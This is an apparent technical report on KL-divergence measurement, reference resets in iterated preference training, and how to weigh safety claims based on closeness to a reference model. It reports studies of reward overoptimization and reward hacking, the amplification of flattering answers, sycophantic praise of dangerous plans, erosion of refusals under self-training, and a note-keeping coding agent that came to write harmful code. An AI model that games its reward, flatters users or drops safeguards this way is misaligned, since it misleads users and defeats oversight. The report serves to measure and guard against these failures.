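K1 is the plain log-ratio, and GRPO uses K3. Zhang and Ba tabulate which estimators have the right average. K1 does by definition. K3 does too, because it adds w − 1 to K1, and w averages exactly 1 over the policy's own samples. K2 is biased. Logging needs only the right average, but training also needs the right gradient, and none of the three estimators has both.

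K3 has low variance only when the model is close to the reference. Suppose the next token has two possible values and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5.

| Policy's probabilities | True KL | Average of K2 | Standard deviation of K1 | Standard deviation of K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.199 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.637 | 0.308 | 0.457 | 4.47 |

K3 is about 36 times less noisy than K1 when the policy is close to the reference, but ten times noisier when it is far away, because w reaches 50 for the token that the policy almost never samples. K3 therefore suits per-round divergence, while K1 is safer for divergence from π_0 after many rounds. K2 is a poor choice for the cumulative log because its estimate in the second row is less than half of the true value.

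K1 has its own weakness. A true KL divergence is never negative, but an average of sampled log-ratios can be. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, call this estimate rough and ill-behaved for that reason. They still sample responses, but at each position they sum over every token in the vocabulary:

Σ_w π(w) · log( π(w) / π_ref(w) ),

where w now stands for a token. They cite a proof by Amini and colleagues that this is unbiased and has lower variance. Some noise remains, because the sampled responses determine which positions enter the sum.

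Computing the full sum requires both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, typically 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, at every position. Zhang and Ba reduce the memory needed with a top-k estimator. It computes the sum exactly for the k most likely tokens, then draws one token from the rest and weights its log-ratio by the total probability of those remaining tokens. On average, the estimate equals the full sum for any k.

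Dropping the sampled remainder barely affected their training results at k = 32, with 42.2% average accuracy against 42.3%, but developers should still include it in logged measurements. Suppose the policy has moved 10% of its probability from the top tokens to tokens that the reference almost never used. The truncated sum is then 0.9 · log(0.9), or −0.09 nats, and it leaves out the new behavior that a developer is looking for. For a periodic measurement, the developer can also compute the full sum one response at a time, discarding the probabilities after each, so truncating to save memory is seldom necessary.

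### Per-token averages and whole-response totals

The divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to treat a response as one decision or as a series of decisions about tokens. A divergence of 0.1 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a 100-token answer and 200 nats over 2,000 tokens of reasoning. The limits given earlier, such as Δr/β, apply to whole responses, so a per-token figure can make a large drift look negligible.

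Implementations differ in whether they report the total KL divergence or the average per token. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, divides the summed log-ratio by the number of tokens, T, and calls the result equivalent to a one-sample estimate of the KL divergence, but it is that estimate divided by T. The choice matters more when answers grow longer, as they often do in iterative preference training. If the average answer grows from 100 to 400 tokens and the per-token figure stays at 0.1 nats, the total rises from 10 to 40 nats.

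Developers can't always recover the average total per response from averaged per-token figures. Suppose one response has 10 tokens at 0.5 nats each and another has 1,000 tokens at 0.01 nats each. Their totals are 5 and 10 nats, which average 7.5. Averaging the two per-token figures gives 0.255, and multiplying by the mean length of 505 tokens gives about 129 nats. Developers should therefore log each response's total and length.

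*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) does the conversion correctly for responses of a fixed length H, where the total is H times the mean token-level divergence D. It then bounds how much the average reward on an earlier task can change:

change in average reward ≤ B · √(H · D / 2),

where B bounds the size of the reward. With B = 1, H = 100 and D = 0.1, the bound is 2.2, more than the reward could change anyway. To guarantee a change below 0.1 for 500-token responses, D would have to stay below 0.00004 nats. At the distances that long training produces, developers have to measure old skills directly.

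### Finding behavior that the model has lost

A penalty on KL(π_t, π_0) only weakly discourages a policy from losing behavior, and logging the same quantity barely reveals the loss. Suppose π_0 responds to a kind of request with a clarifying question 10% of the time, and π_t gradually stops asking these questions while keeping the relative proportions of all other responses. As the probability of a clarifying question falls to zero, KL(π_t, π_0) on these requests rises to only about 0.105 nats, while KL(π_0, π_t) grows without bound.

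| Share of clarifying questions under π_t | KL(π_t, π_0) | KL(π_0, π_t) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.105 nats | 0.596 nats |
| 0.0001% | 0.105 nats | 1.056 nats |

Reverse KL, KL(π_t, π_0), can't exceed 0.105 nats in this example even if the questions vanish, while forward KL, KL(π_0, π_t), keeps growing as they become rarer. To estimate forward KL, the developer scores the stored π_0 samples under the current policy and averages log(π_0/π_t). This needs no new samples and no second pass through π_0.

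In GRPO, the average value of K3 is reverse KL, but Zhang and Ba point out that its gradient is the gradient of forward KL. The term −log w contributes nothing to the average gradient when the gradient doesn't pass through sampling, and the remaining term, w, pushes the policy to keep the reference's tokens likely. A GRPO run can therefore log reverse KL while training against forward KL, and its penalty protects against losing behavior better than the reverse KL formula implies. After a reset, it protects only behavior that the new reference still shows.

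Samples from π_0 reveal movement away from a model. The loss on held-out human text measures the link to people more directly. For human-written responses y, the policy's loss is the average of −log π_t(y|x). Subtracting π_0's loss on the same text gives

loss(π_t) − loss(π_0) = KL(human, π_t) − KL(human, π_0),

because the entropy of human writing is the same in both losses and cancels. A developer can't measure either distance to human writing on its own, but this difference shows whether training has increased it. If the loss on 200-token responses rises from 1.9 to 2.3 nats per token, the policy is 80 nats per response further from human text than π_0 was.

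The text used to measure loss must be written by people and absent from the training data, which rules out much recent web text. It should also cover the same kinds of request as the prompt set, since a conversational model may assign low probability to a newspaper article just because of its format. The negotiation researchers used a version of this check when they reported their agents' perplexity on human dialogues. A low loss on human text doesn't prove that the policy writes like people, because it may assign reasonable probability to each token of a human answer and still almost always give another kind of answer. Developers therefore need to measure reverse KL as well.

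### How reward and distance were related in 2022

A distance in nats doesn't by itself show whether quality has suffered. The standard way to find out is to plot an independent measure of quality against the divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of responses labeled by the gold model, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

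They plotted scores against d = √KL(π, π_init), where π_init is the SFT model. They took the square root partly from Anthropic's 2022 work on its early assistant, which had found that the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to √KL. The normal example shows why this is plausible. Its reward rises in proportion to the shift in the mean, and its KL divergence rises with the square of the shift, so the reward is proportional to √KL. But the score in that relation is the proxy. Gao and colleagues also found roughly linear growth for their proxy scores at larger distances, while the gold score rose and then fell:

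best-of-n sampling: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n sampling, they fitted the formula to data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They warn that the RL formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

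According to the formulas, the gold score falls back to its starting level when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak under best-of-n sampling, or e² (about 7.4) times under RL. A developer who sees the gold score level off and keeps training can therefore lose the whole gain.

Gao and colleagues also extended the RL formula to iterated training, in which developers collect new labels and retrain the reward model each round. They assumed that a and b stay the same and that d adds up across rounds, as it does when every step goes in the same direction. For k rounds that each cover a distance of d/k, the gold score is

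R = d · ( a − b·log(d/k) ).

After k rounds, the score at distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, is k times the score that a single round would reach at distance d/k. The peak score is therefore k times higher, and the policy reaches it at a KL divergence k² times larger. With ten rounds, the score would keep rising until the divergence was a hundred times larger than at the single-round peak. This result assumes that each new reward model is as accurate around the current policy as the first was around the SFT model, and Gao and colleagues called for tests of their assumptions.

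### What iterated runs showed in 2025

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran such a test in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they collected labels on 1,000 instructions and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with β = 0.0001. They plotted the gold score against KL divergence from the SFT model.

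In the first round, the score collapsed beyond about 200 nats of divergence and fell below its starting level. By the fourth round, runs that restarted from the SFT model kept positive scores even at high divergence, and they did best when the reward model was trained on preference data from all rounds. New labels made larger distances safer, as Gao and colleagues had predicted, but the gains shrank after about three rounds.

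Runs that continued from the previous round's policy did much worse. They started each round at a high KL from the SFT model, and after overoptimizing again in the second round they never recovered. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, while runs that restarted from the SFT model, with the same sampling of old and new labels, kept improving. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy over prolonged training. Starting from a mixture of the round's initial and final weights led to steadier progress, but the runs that had overoptimized most still didn't recover.

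This is the clearest measured link between carrying a policy forward and losing quality, though it doesn't isolate the effect of resets. The paper states that the mixture runs penalized distance from their starting point. Continuing from the last policy is the extreme case of a mixture, so the reference probably moved in those runs too. At β = 0.0001 the penalty was so weak that the starting weights likely mattered more than the reference. The rounds were also long enough to pass the peak, whereas the formula for k rounds favors short steps.

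The same experiment shows that average scores can hide a mismatch between proxy and gold scores. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions and found that the mismatch grew again at high KL in every round, even in rounds where the averages were close. A developer should plot the mean, spread and extremes of the independent score against the cumulative divergence.

### Equal distances with different outcomes

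Gao and colleagues warned against comparing methods by KL, because RL used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score. A policy can change in ways that raise KL but barely affect its score, while a small change can affect the score a great deal. Within their RL runs, however, different penalty weights gave the same gold score at the same KL, and the penalty acted like early stopping. They suspected that this finding was sensitive to training settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that TR-DPO's answers outscored DPO's at the same divergence from the SFT model, which confirms that distance alone is a poor guide to quality.

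Brown and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts and answer in dialogues, using both PPO and their own method, which learns the value of each possible next token. The two methods scored about equally on reward minus the KL penalty, but AI judges consistently preferred the answers from the new method. Because the score combines reward and distance, the two policies need not have been equally far from the SFT model.

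Policies about equally far from the original in KL can behave differently. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Some runs used a learned reward model that scores camera images, and others used the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. Both sets of policies ended about equally far from the initial policy in KL. Over five runs with each reward, task success rose by 10.2 percentage points with the learned reward and 13.9 with the simulator's. The rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer and failed the task rose by 10.9 points with the learned reward and 1.6 with the simulator's. A developer tracking only KL and task success would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

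Luo and colleagues explain the result with the exponential solution, which language model developers can also use as a check before training. An outcome becomes more common when its average reward is higher than that of the responses it competes with. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are wrong with a reward of 0, 30% are correct with a reward of 1, and 10% are wrong but flattering with a reward of 0.8. The average reward is 0.38, so flattering answers will become more common at first, even though correct answers score higher. With β = 1, one exact round raises correct answers to 49.8% and flattering ones to 13.6%. After a reset, a second round raises them to 66.9% and 15.0%. In the third, flattering answers fall to 14.3% because the plain wrong answers they had been replacing are mostly gone.

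A developer runs the check by sorting a sample of the reference's responses into categories and comparing each category's average reward with the overall average. The responses that each category competes with change from round to round, so the developer has to repeat the check after every reset. Luo and colleagues report that the check's predictions held in all nine of their studies, but those studies used robot policies with a few easily labeled outcomes, whereas in open conversation someone has to think of a category before it can be checked.

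### Checks on behavior itself

A serious change in behavior can have little effect on the divergence, even when the divergence is computed exactly. Suppose π_0 refuses 98% of a set of harmful requests and the current policy refuses 90%. The model now complies five times as often, yet this change requires a divergence of only 0.08 nats on those prompts. In a run that is 20 nats from π_0, nobody would notice it in the log. The developer should therefore run the same behavioral tests on π_0 and on each round's policy, with the sampling settings that users will get.

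| Property | Measurement after each round |
|---|---|
| Diversity | Similarity among 16 responses to the same prompt, and the entropy of the next token |
| Length | Median and 95th percentile, for each kind of request |
| Fluency | Blind comparisons by native speakers, or a scorer that agrees with them |
| Language mixing | Share of responses, and of reasoning steps, in a language other than the user's |
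| Readable reasoning | Whether a person can follow the steps and predict the answer before seeing it |
| Refusals | Refusal rates on harmful requests and, separately, on harmless ones that resemble them |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on questions with known answers, and how often the model admits it doesn't know |

Zhang and Ba found that their search agent kept a higher entropy for most of training with forward KL as the penalty than with reverse KL, and reached 42.3% average accuracy against 36.4%. Adding a term that favored entropy raised reverse KL to 42.5%. They also suggest that their moving reference counters the loss of variety common in reasoning training, because it raised success over 16 attempts as well as on a single one. This links a soft update to more diversity than a fixed reference gives, but only in reaching correct answers, since success over 16 attempts doesn't measure whether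 the model still writes in as many ways.

Fluency can survive training well. Samuel and colleagues taught a Norwegian model to follow instructions, using RL on its own responses with a penalty for moving away from its original state. Its fluency score stayed near 93% after the first 50 steps. They repeated the training with eight judge models, whose fluency ranged from 39% to 84%, and the resulting policies all scored between 92% and 94%. They attribute this to the policy learning only from its own samples, which were fluent because of its pretraining on Norwegian text. Training on machine-translated responses instead lowered fluency, and native speakers preferred the RL model to the one trained on translations in 67.5% of comparisons.

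The run began at 87.5% in part because the model sometimes answered in English after a short stage of English fine-tuning. A low fluency score can therefore reflect a switch of language rather than bad Norwegian, so developers should count the two separately. Samuel and colleagues also show how to build a scorer for a language with few resources. They trained theirs to prefer corrected sentences from language learners over the uncorrected ones, and original sentences over versions translated into English and back. It agreed with the native speakers' consensus in 85.5% of clear cases, about as often as individual speakers did.

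The reference in that experiment never moved, so the result doesn't show that fluency would survive resets. It does suggest that a policy learning from its own responses is under no strong pressure to become less fluent when its judge scores other qualities. The same may not hold for reasoning text when the reward depends only on the final answer. To find reasoning that has become hard to read, developers can rank passages by log(π_t/π_0) per token and read the highest. Passages that are unusual under π_0 may contain new skills, private abbreviations or a mixture of languages, and the ratio doesn't distinguish between these.

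A change measured after a series of resets may not be due to the resets, because new data, more training steps and a different reward model are usually introduced in the same rounds. To isolate the effect of the reference, a developer can branch a run at a checkpoint, train one branch with the old reference and the other with a reset, keep everything else the same, including the optimizer's state, and then run the full set of checks on both. The branches should run for several rounds, since a difference may not appear after one. The comparison is most useful at the penalty weight and round length planned for the main run.

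## Judging a safety claim that rests on closeness to human behavior

Suppose a developer tells an assessor that a model is safe because training kept it close to its reference. For some harmful behavior X, such as helping a user write malware, the full argument is:

1. The original reference, π_0, learned from human behavior and rarely does X.
2. The released policy, π_T, is close to π_0.
3. A policy that is close to π_0 can't do X much more often than π_0 does.
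4. Therefore π_T rarely does X.

Step 1 is a claim about one frozen model, and the developer can test it. Step 3 is a mathematical fact if the developer measures closeness in a suitable way. A reset breaks step 2. After a hard reset, the penalty and the training log both measure distance from π_(T−1), so they show only that the released policy is close to the policy from one round earlier.

The developer could rewrite the argument around π_(T−1), and it would still be valid. But step 1 would then be that π_(T−1) rarely does X, which the human data behind π_0 doesn't establish. The developer would have to test π_(T−1) for X, and could just as easily test π_T.

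A developer may instead report that no round moved the policy by more than 0.02 nats. Ten such rounds with resets can raise the probability of a behavior from one in a million to 63% or leave it unchanged, and the log would look the same in both cases. An assessor who also knows the number of rounds can calculate the worst case, but without that number they can't put a limit on X from the report.

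### How much divergence the claim can afford

The assessor needs the probability p that π_0 does X and the highest probability q of X that they would accept in the released model. They can turn these into a limit on training in two ways.

One argument uses the density ratio, π_T(y|x)/π_0(y|x). If behavior X has probability at most p under π_0, and no response has become more than q/p times as likely, then X has probability at most q under π_T. With resets, each exactly optimized round can multiply a response's probability by up to exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward and β is the KL penalty coefficient, so this bound guarantees the claim after T rounds only if T · R/β ≤ log(q/p).

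The other uses KL divergence. Sorting all responses into "X" and "not X" discards information, and discarding information can only lower a KL divergence. The claim therefore holds if

KL(π_T, π_0) ≤ q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

The table applies both tests to a behavior that π_0 shows once in a million responses. The last column assumes that R and β are both 1.

| Highest acceptable probability of X | Density ratio the claim can afford | KL from π_0 the claim can afford | Hard resets that still fit |
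|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.000014 nats | 1 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.00036 nats | 3 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.0059 nats | 5 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.082 nats | 8 |

At β = 0.1, a single round can multiply a probability by about 22,000, so the ratio test fails in every row before the first reset.

The KL limits are so small that almost any useful training exceeds them. Training a policy to give the better of two responses moves it 0.19 nats, more than 500 times the limit in the second row. Yet that training can at most double the probability of any response, so X would rise from one in a million to at most two in a million. The policy would still pass the ratio test after six such rounds with resets. An assessor should therefore prefer evidence about density ratios, though it is harder to get, because the guarantee applies to exact optima and nobody can check the ratio for every possible response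 of a real network.

Developers can't check the KL limit by adding up per-round values. If the highest acceptable probability is 0.1%, the table gives a limit of 0.0059 nats. With a cap of 0.001 nats per round and resets, the worst-case probability already reaches 0.12% after the second round, even though the sum of the caps stays under the limit for five rounds.

The value of p also needs evidence. If a behavior doesn't appear in n independent samples, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that π_0 does X less than once in a million responses takes three million samples without X. A developer with only 3,000 such samples knows only that p is below 0.1%. If the acceptable level is 1%, the claim would allow a ratio of up to 10, or 0.014 nats, and one reset at R = β = 1. If the acceptable level is below 0.1%, the claim would allow no divergence from π_0.

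Direct tests make the argument from closeness unnecessary for common behaviors. If none of 300 responses from π_T contain X, that shows X occurs less than 1% of the time on those prompts. Closeness to π_0 matters mostly for behavior that is too rare to sample or that testers don't know how to trigger, and in those cases the safety claim allows the least divergence.

A failed test means only that closeness gives no assurance about X, so the developer needs other evidence. It doesn't mean that X has become common. Both limits assume the worst case, in which all the divergence comes from making X more common, and in most training little or none of it does.

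### When the prompts change

A measurement of divergence from π_0 covers only the prompts the developer tested, and a deployed system may add text to its prompts that no test contained. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent that keeps notes on strategies from past tasks and adds them to later prompts. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights did not change. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any notes and 54.4% after three rounds of collecting them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

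In that experiment, π_T and π_0 are the same network, so the divergence between them is zero on every prompt. The conclusion fails because step 1 was true only of prompts without the notes. An assessor should ask for tests of both models in the contexts that users and tools will create.

### What closeness to the original is worth

Some researchers value the human-derived prior because it makes a model predictable. Meta's Diplomacy team, for example, used it to keep its agents' style of play compatible with people's. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, advise developers to limit consecutive rounds of DPO and to restart from the initial model between rounds. They also suggest mixing in supervised training on a fixed, curated dataset, because they doubt that DPO's penalty on token probabilities can prevent slow drift in broader tendencies. If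 the trained model stays close to the initial model, an assessor who knows how the initial model behaves can form reasonable expectations about the trained one.

The strongest objection to such a claim is the tradeoff shown in the table above. A penalty strong enough to guarantee that rare behavior stays rare would leave almost no room for training, while a penalty that allows useful training guarantees little. A human-derived model also inherits human faults, so staying close to it doesn't rule out flattery or lying, which are common in human text. Defenders can reasonably answer that a prior is still useful as a default expectation, even when it proves nothing, but a developer who takes this position should describe the evidence as suggestive and not as a safety guarantee.

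Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even a fixed reference is a weak guarantee, because in unfamiliar situations a model that imitates people must leave some probability for simple behavior that people would never show. In their experiment, an agent playing a teacher was allowed to diverge from the reference by a total of 20 nats, and it used that budget to switch to saying nothing.

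However, 20 nats is a very loose budget. It allows any behavior with an initial probability above one in 485 million to become certain, so the experiment is an argument against loose budgets more than against fixed references. A much tighter budget would permit the switch in only a small share of conversations, although the agent would also earn less reward. The weakness of a fixed reference also doesn't make a moving one safer, because each reset lets training amplify the same unlikely behaviors again.

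Other researchers treat the reference as an optimization tool and look elsewhere for safety. Huang and colleagues point out that β must shrink roughly in proportion to ε for training with a fixed reference to get within ε of the highest reward. At β = 0.01 and R = 1, the limit on the density ratio is e^100, which is too loose to support a safety argument. They argue for resets to make training efficient, not to keep the policy human-like.

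In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and colleagues argue that a policy may move far from its starting point as long as it stays where the reward model is accurate, and they reject closeness to the starting point as the main defense against reward hacking. They want training to maximize the reward minus a penalty for the reward model's error on the policy's current responses. Because measuring that error would constantly require new comparisons, they use gradient regularization in place of the penalty.

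An accurate reward protects only the behavior it measures. A perfectly accurate check of math answers doesn't measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, so training can erode refusals even if the model never exploits an error in the check. Evaluation and auditing can catch the loss afterwards, but only if testers think of the behavior and find prompts that trigger it. A fixed reference doesn't depend on testers doing either, although it may be too weak to help. An accurate reward and a fixed reference cover different failures, and a developer can use both.

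### Safety behavior over rounds of self-training

Several studies since 2025 have tracked safety while models trained on their own outputs or on tasks they wrote themselves. Shao and colleagues evaluated published models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model both proposes and solves coding tasks, and found that all of them were less safe after self-training. They then ran the method on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, measuring safety every 10 steps on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and safety declined gradually throughout. Some of the starting models were base models without the usual safety training, so the decline there was in whatever caution they already had. In another test, an agent that had learned to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

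In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started from instruction-tuned models, which already refused nearly all harmful requests. They trained three models for 500 steps with EVOL-RL, which improves math reasoning, and tested them on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench.

| Model | Refusals before training | Refusals after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.0% | 69.9% |
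| Gemma 2 2B | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Absolute-Zero training produced a similar decline. Liu and colleagues' loss for EVOL-RL clips each update relative to the previous policy and has no penalty toward a reference. So the models lost about a quarter of their refusals even though the method was designed to keep every step small. This is good evidence that small steps alone don't preserve refusals, but it doesn't show what a KL penalty toward π_0 would have done, because the study didn't test one.

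### Anchoring only the parts behind refusals

Liu and colleagues tested a different fixed anchor. They used a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features and identified the 1.2% to 1.8% that contributed most to refusals. During training, they penalized changes in these features relative to the original model. Refusals stayed above 95%, and capability improved as much as in unrestricted training. This held for up to 5,000 steps in a longer test. When they added a safety reward model instead, refusals declined more slowly, but capability also improved less.

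The method keeps a lasting link to the original model while leaving the rest of the network free to change, which makes it an alternative to a penalty on output probabilities. However, the link is to the refusals of a safety-trained model, not to human behavior in general. At the setting Liu and colleagues recommend, the model also refused up to 18% of harmless requests. They give the penalty weight as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and report a refusal rate of only about 90% at a weight of 0.5, so it is unclear which setting produced the main result.

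The mathematical guarantee is that if the penalized quantity stays below ε, the refusal rate can't change by more than C · √ε, where C depends on properties of the network. An assessor can't apply this limit without a value for C. The guarantee also depends on having found the right features. Switching off the selected features in the Llama model reduced refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, which suggests that other parts of the network support refusals too.

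*SafeEvo* (2026) adds to that doubt. It followed the internal components behind refusals in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over several checkpoints of safety training. The components changed gradually, and different sets of them could support refusals. Liu and colleagues choose their features once, from the original model, assuming that fine-tuning mostly preserves them. If refusals came to depend on other features, the anchored ones could stay in place while refusals declined. *SafeEvo* studied supervised safety training, not self-training, so it doesn't show that this happens, but it is a reason to measure refusals directly alongside the penalty.

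### The closest test of a reset

Roe and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing resets. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a trait by training it on 100 examples, then ran repeated cycles of DPO. In each cycle, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, which imitates users who always prefer the newest model. They tested four traits: a mystical and emotional tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), contempt for people, and bad financial advice as a stand-in for misalignment.

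In one version, each cycle started from the previous cycle's model. The bliss and lucky traits grew over the cycles across a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. Contempt for people grew moderately, and the misalignment trait hardly grew. An AI judge still rated most responses as coherent, although sentences became much shorter. In the other version, each cycle restarted from the initial model, and the traits mostly stayed the same. They grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and stopped growing after the second cycle.

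The results fit the algebra of resets, but they don't isolate the effect of resetting the reference. Each cycle used its starting checkpoint as the reference, so the starting weights and the reference changed together. Each cycle made a single pass over 40 to 160 pairs at a low learning rate, which probably left the policy far from its optimum. If so, the starting weights alone could explain the whole difference. Running the other two combinations of starting weights and reference would separate the two causes.

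Continuing from the last model was not enough by itself to make the trait grow. When the researchers repeatedly trained a model on documents it had written, without preference pairs and without restarting, they found no significant growth. The growth under DPO probably depends on the labels, which reward whatever distinguishes the latest model from the initial one. The tests are small, with 12 questions per trait and one model for the DPO runs.

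Sycophancy, the trait closest to a test of honesty, appeared only in the supervised experiments, in which most cycles restarted from the initial model and the loss had no reference policy. A few runs produced fluent praise for dangerous plans, such as stopping medication. When the researchers repeated the runs with new random seeds, sycophancy grew again in 5 of 40 runs that used the same trait-seeded model, and in none of 40 when they retrained that model too.

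In contrast, Wang and colleagues found that attack success on AdvBench stayed close to zero after each of two rounds, both for their method, which learns from users' complaints, and for two comparison methods, SPIN and iterative DPO. Toxicity, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.56 to 1.70 with SPIN and to 1.66 with iterative DPO. SPIN normally resets its reference after every round, so a couple of resets need not damage refusals. However, two rounds are too few to show slow drift. The paper labels its attack figures as percentages, but they may be fractions, since a single success among 520 requests would already be 0.19%.

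None of these studies isolates the effect of resetting the reference. They show that refusals can fall quickly during self-training, that a fixed anchor inside the network can prevent much of that decline, and that preference training which builds on its own checkpoints can strengthen a trait. Likewise, an assessor shouldn't count a laboratory incident as evidence about resets unless the laboratory's own investigators identified the reference as a cause.

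### What a developer should disclose

An assessor can check a closeness claim only with information that training reports often leave out.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| References | Every model that served as a reference, including π_0, and whether people or other models wrote the data behind π_0 |
| Resets | The step of each reset, whether it was hard or soft (with the decay d), and the weights from which each round started |
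| Training strength | β, the range of the reward and the number of gradient steps in every round |
| Cumulative divergence | KL(π_T, π_0) and KL(π_0, π_T) as totals per response, with standard errors, the prompts used, and the prompts with the largest values |
| Human data | The rounds in which people supplied new responses or comparisons, how many, and who or what labeled the rest |
| Behavioral tests | The same tests on π_0 and π_T, with the same sampling settings and realistic contexts, and the number of responses behind each rate |

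Developers should also give assessors a way to run π_0. Otherwise nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison.

Here is an invented example of how an assessor would use these items. A developer reports four rounds with a hard reset between rounds, R = 1, β = 0.5, and a cumulative divergence of 3.1 nats. Neither π_0 nor π_T did X in 30,000 responses to harmful requests.

The clean samples from π_0 show that p is below 0.01%. Four exact rounds at these settings can multiply a probability by up to e^8, or about 3,000, which would allow X in 30% of responses. The KL test doesn't give a tighter limit, since 3.1 nats would allow 41%. But the clean samples from π_T limit X to 0.01% on the prompts tested. The developer's claim therefore depends entirely on the tests of the released model, and the assessor should spend the remaining time checking whether those 30,000 prompts resemble what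 users and attackers will send.
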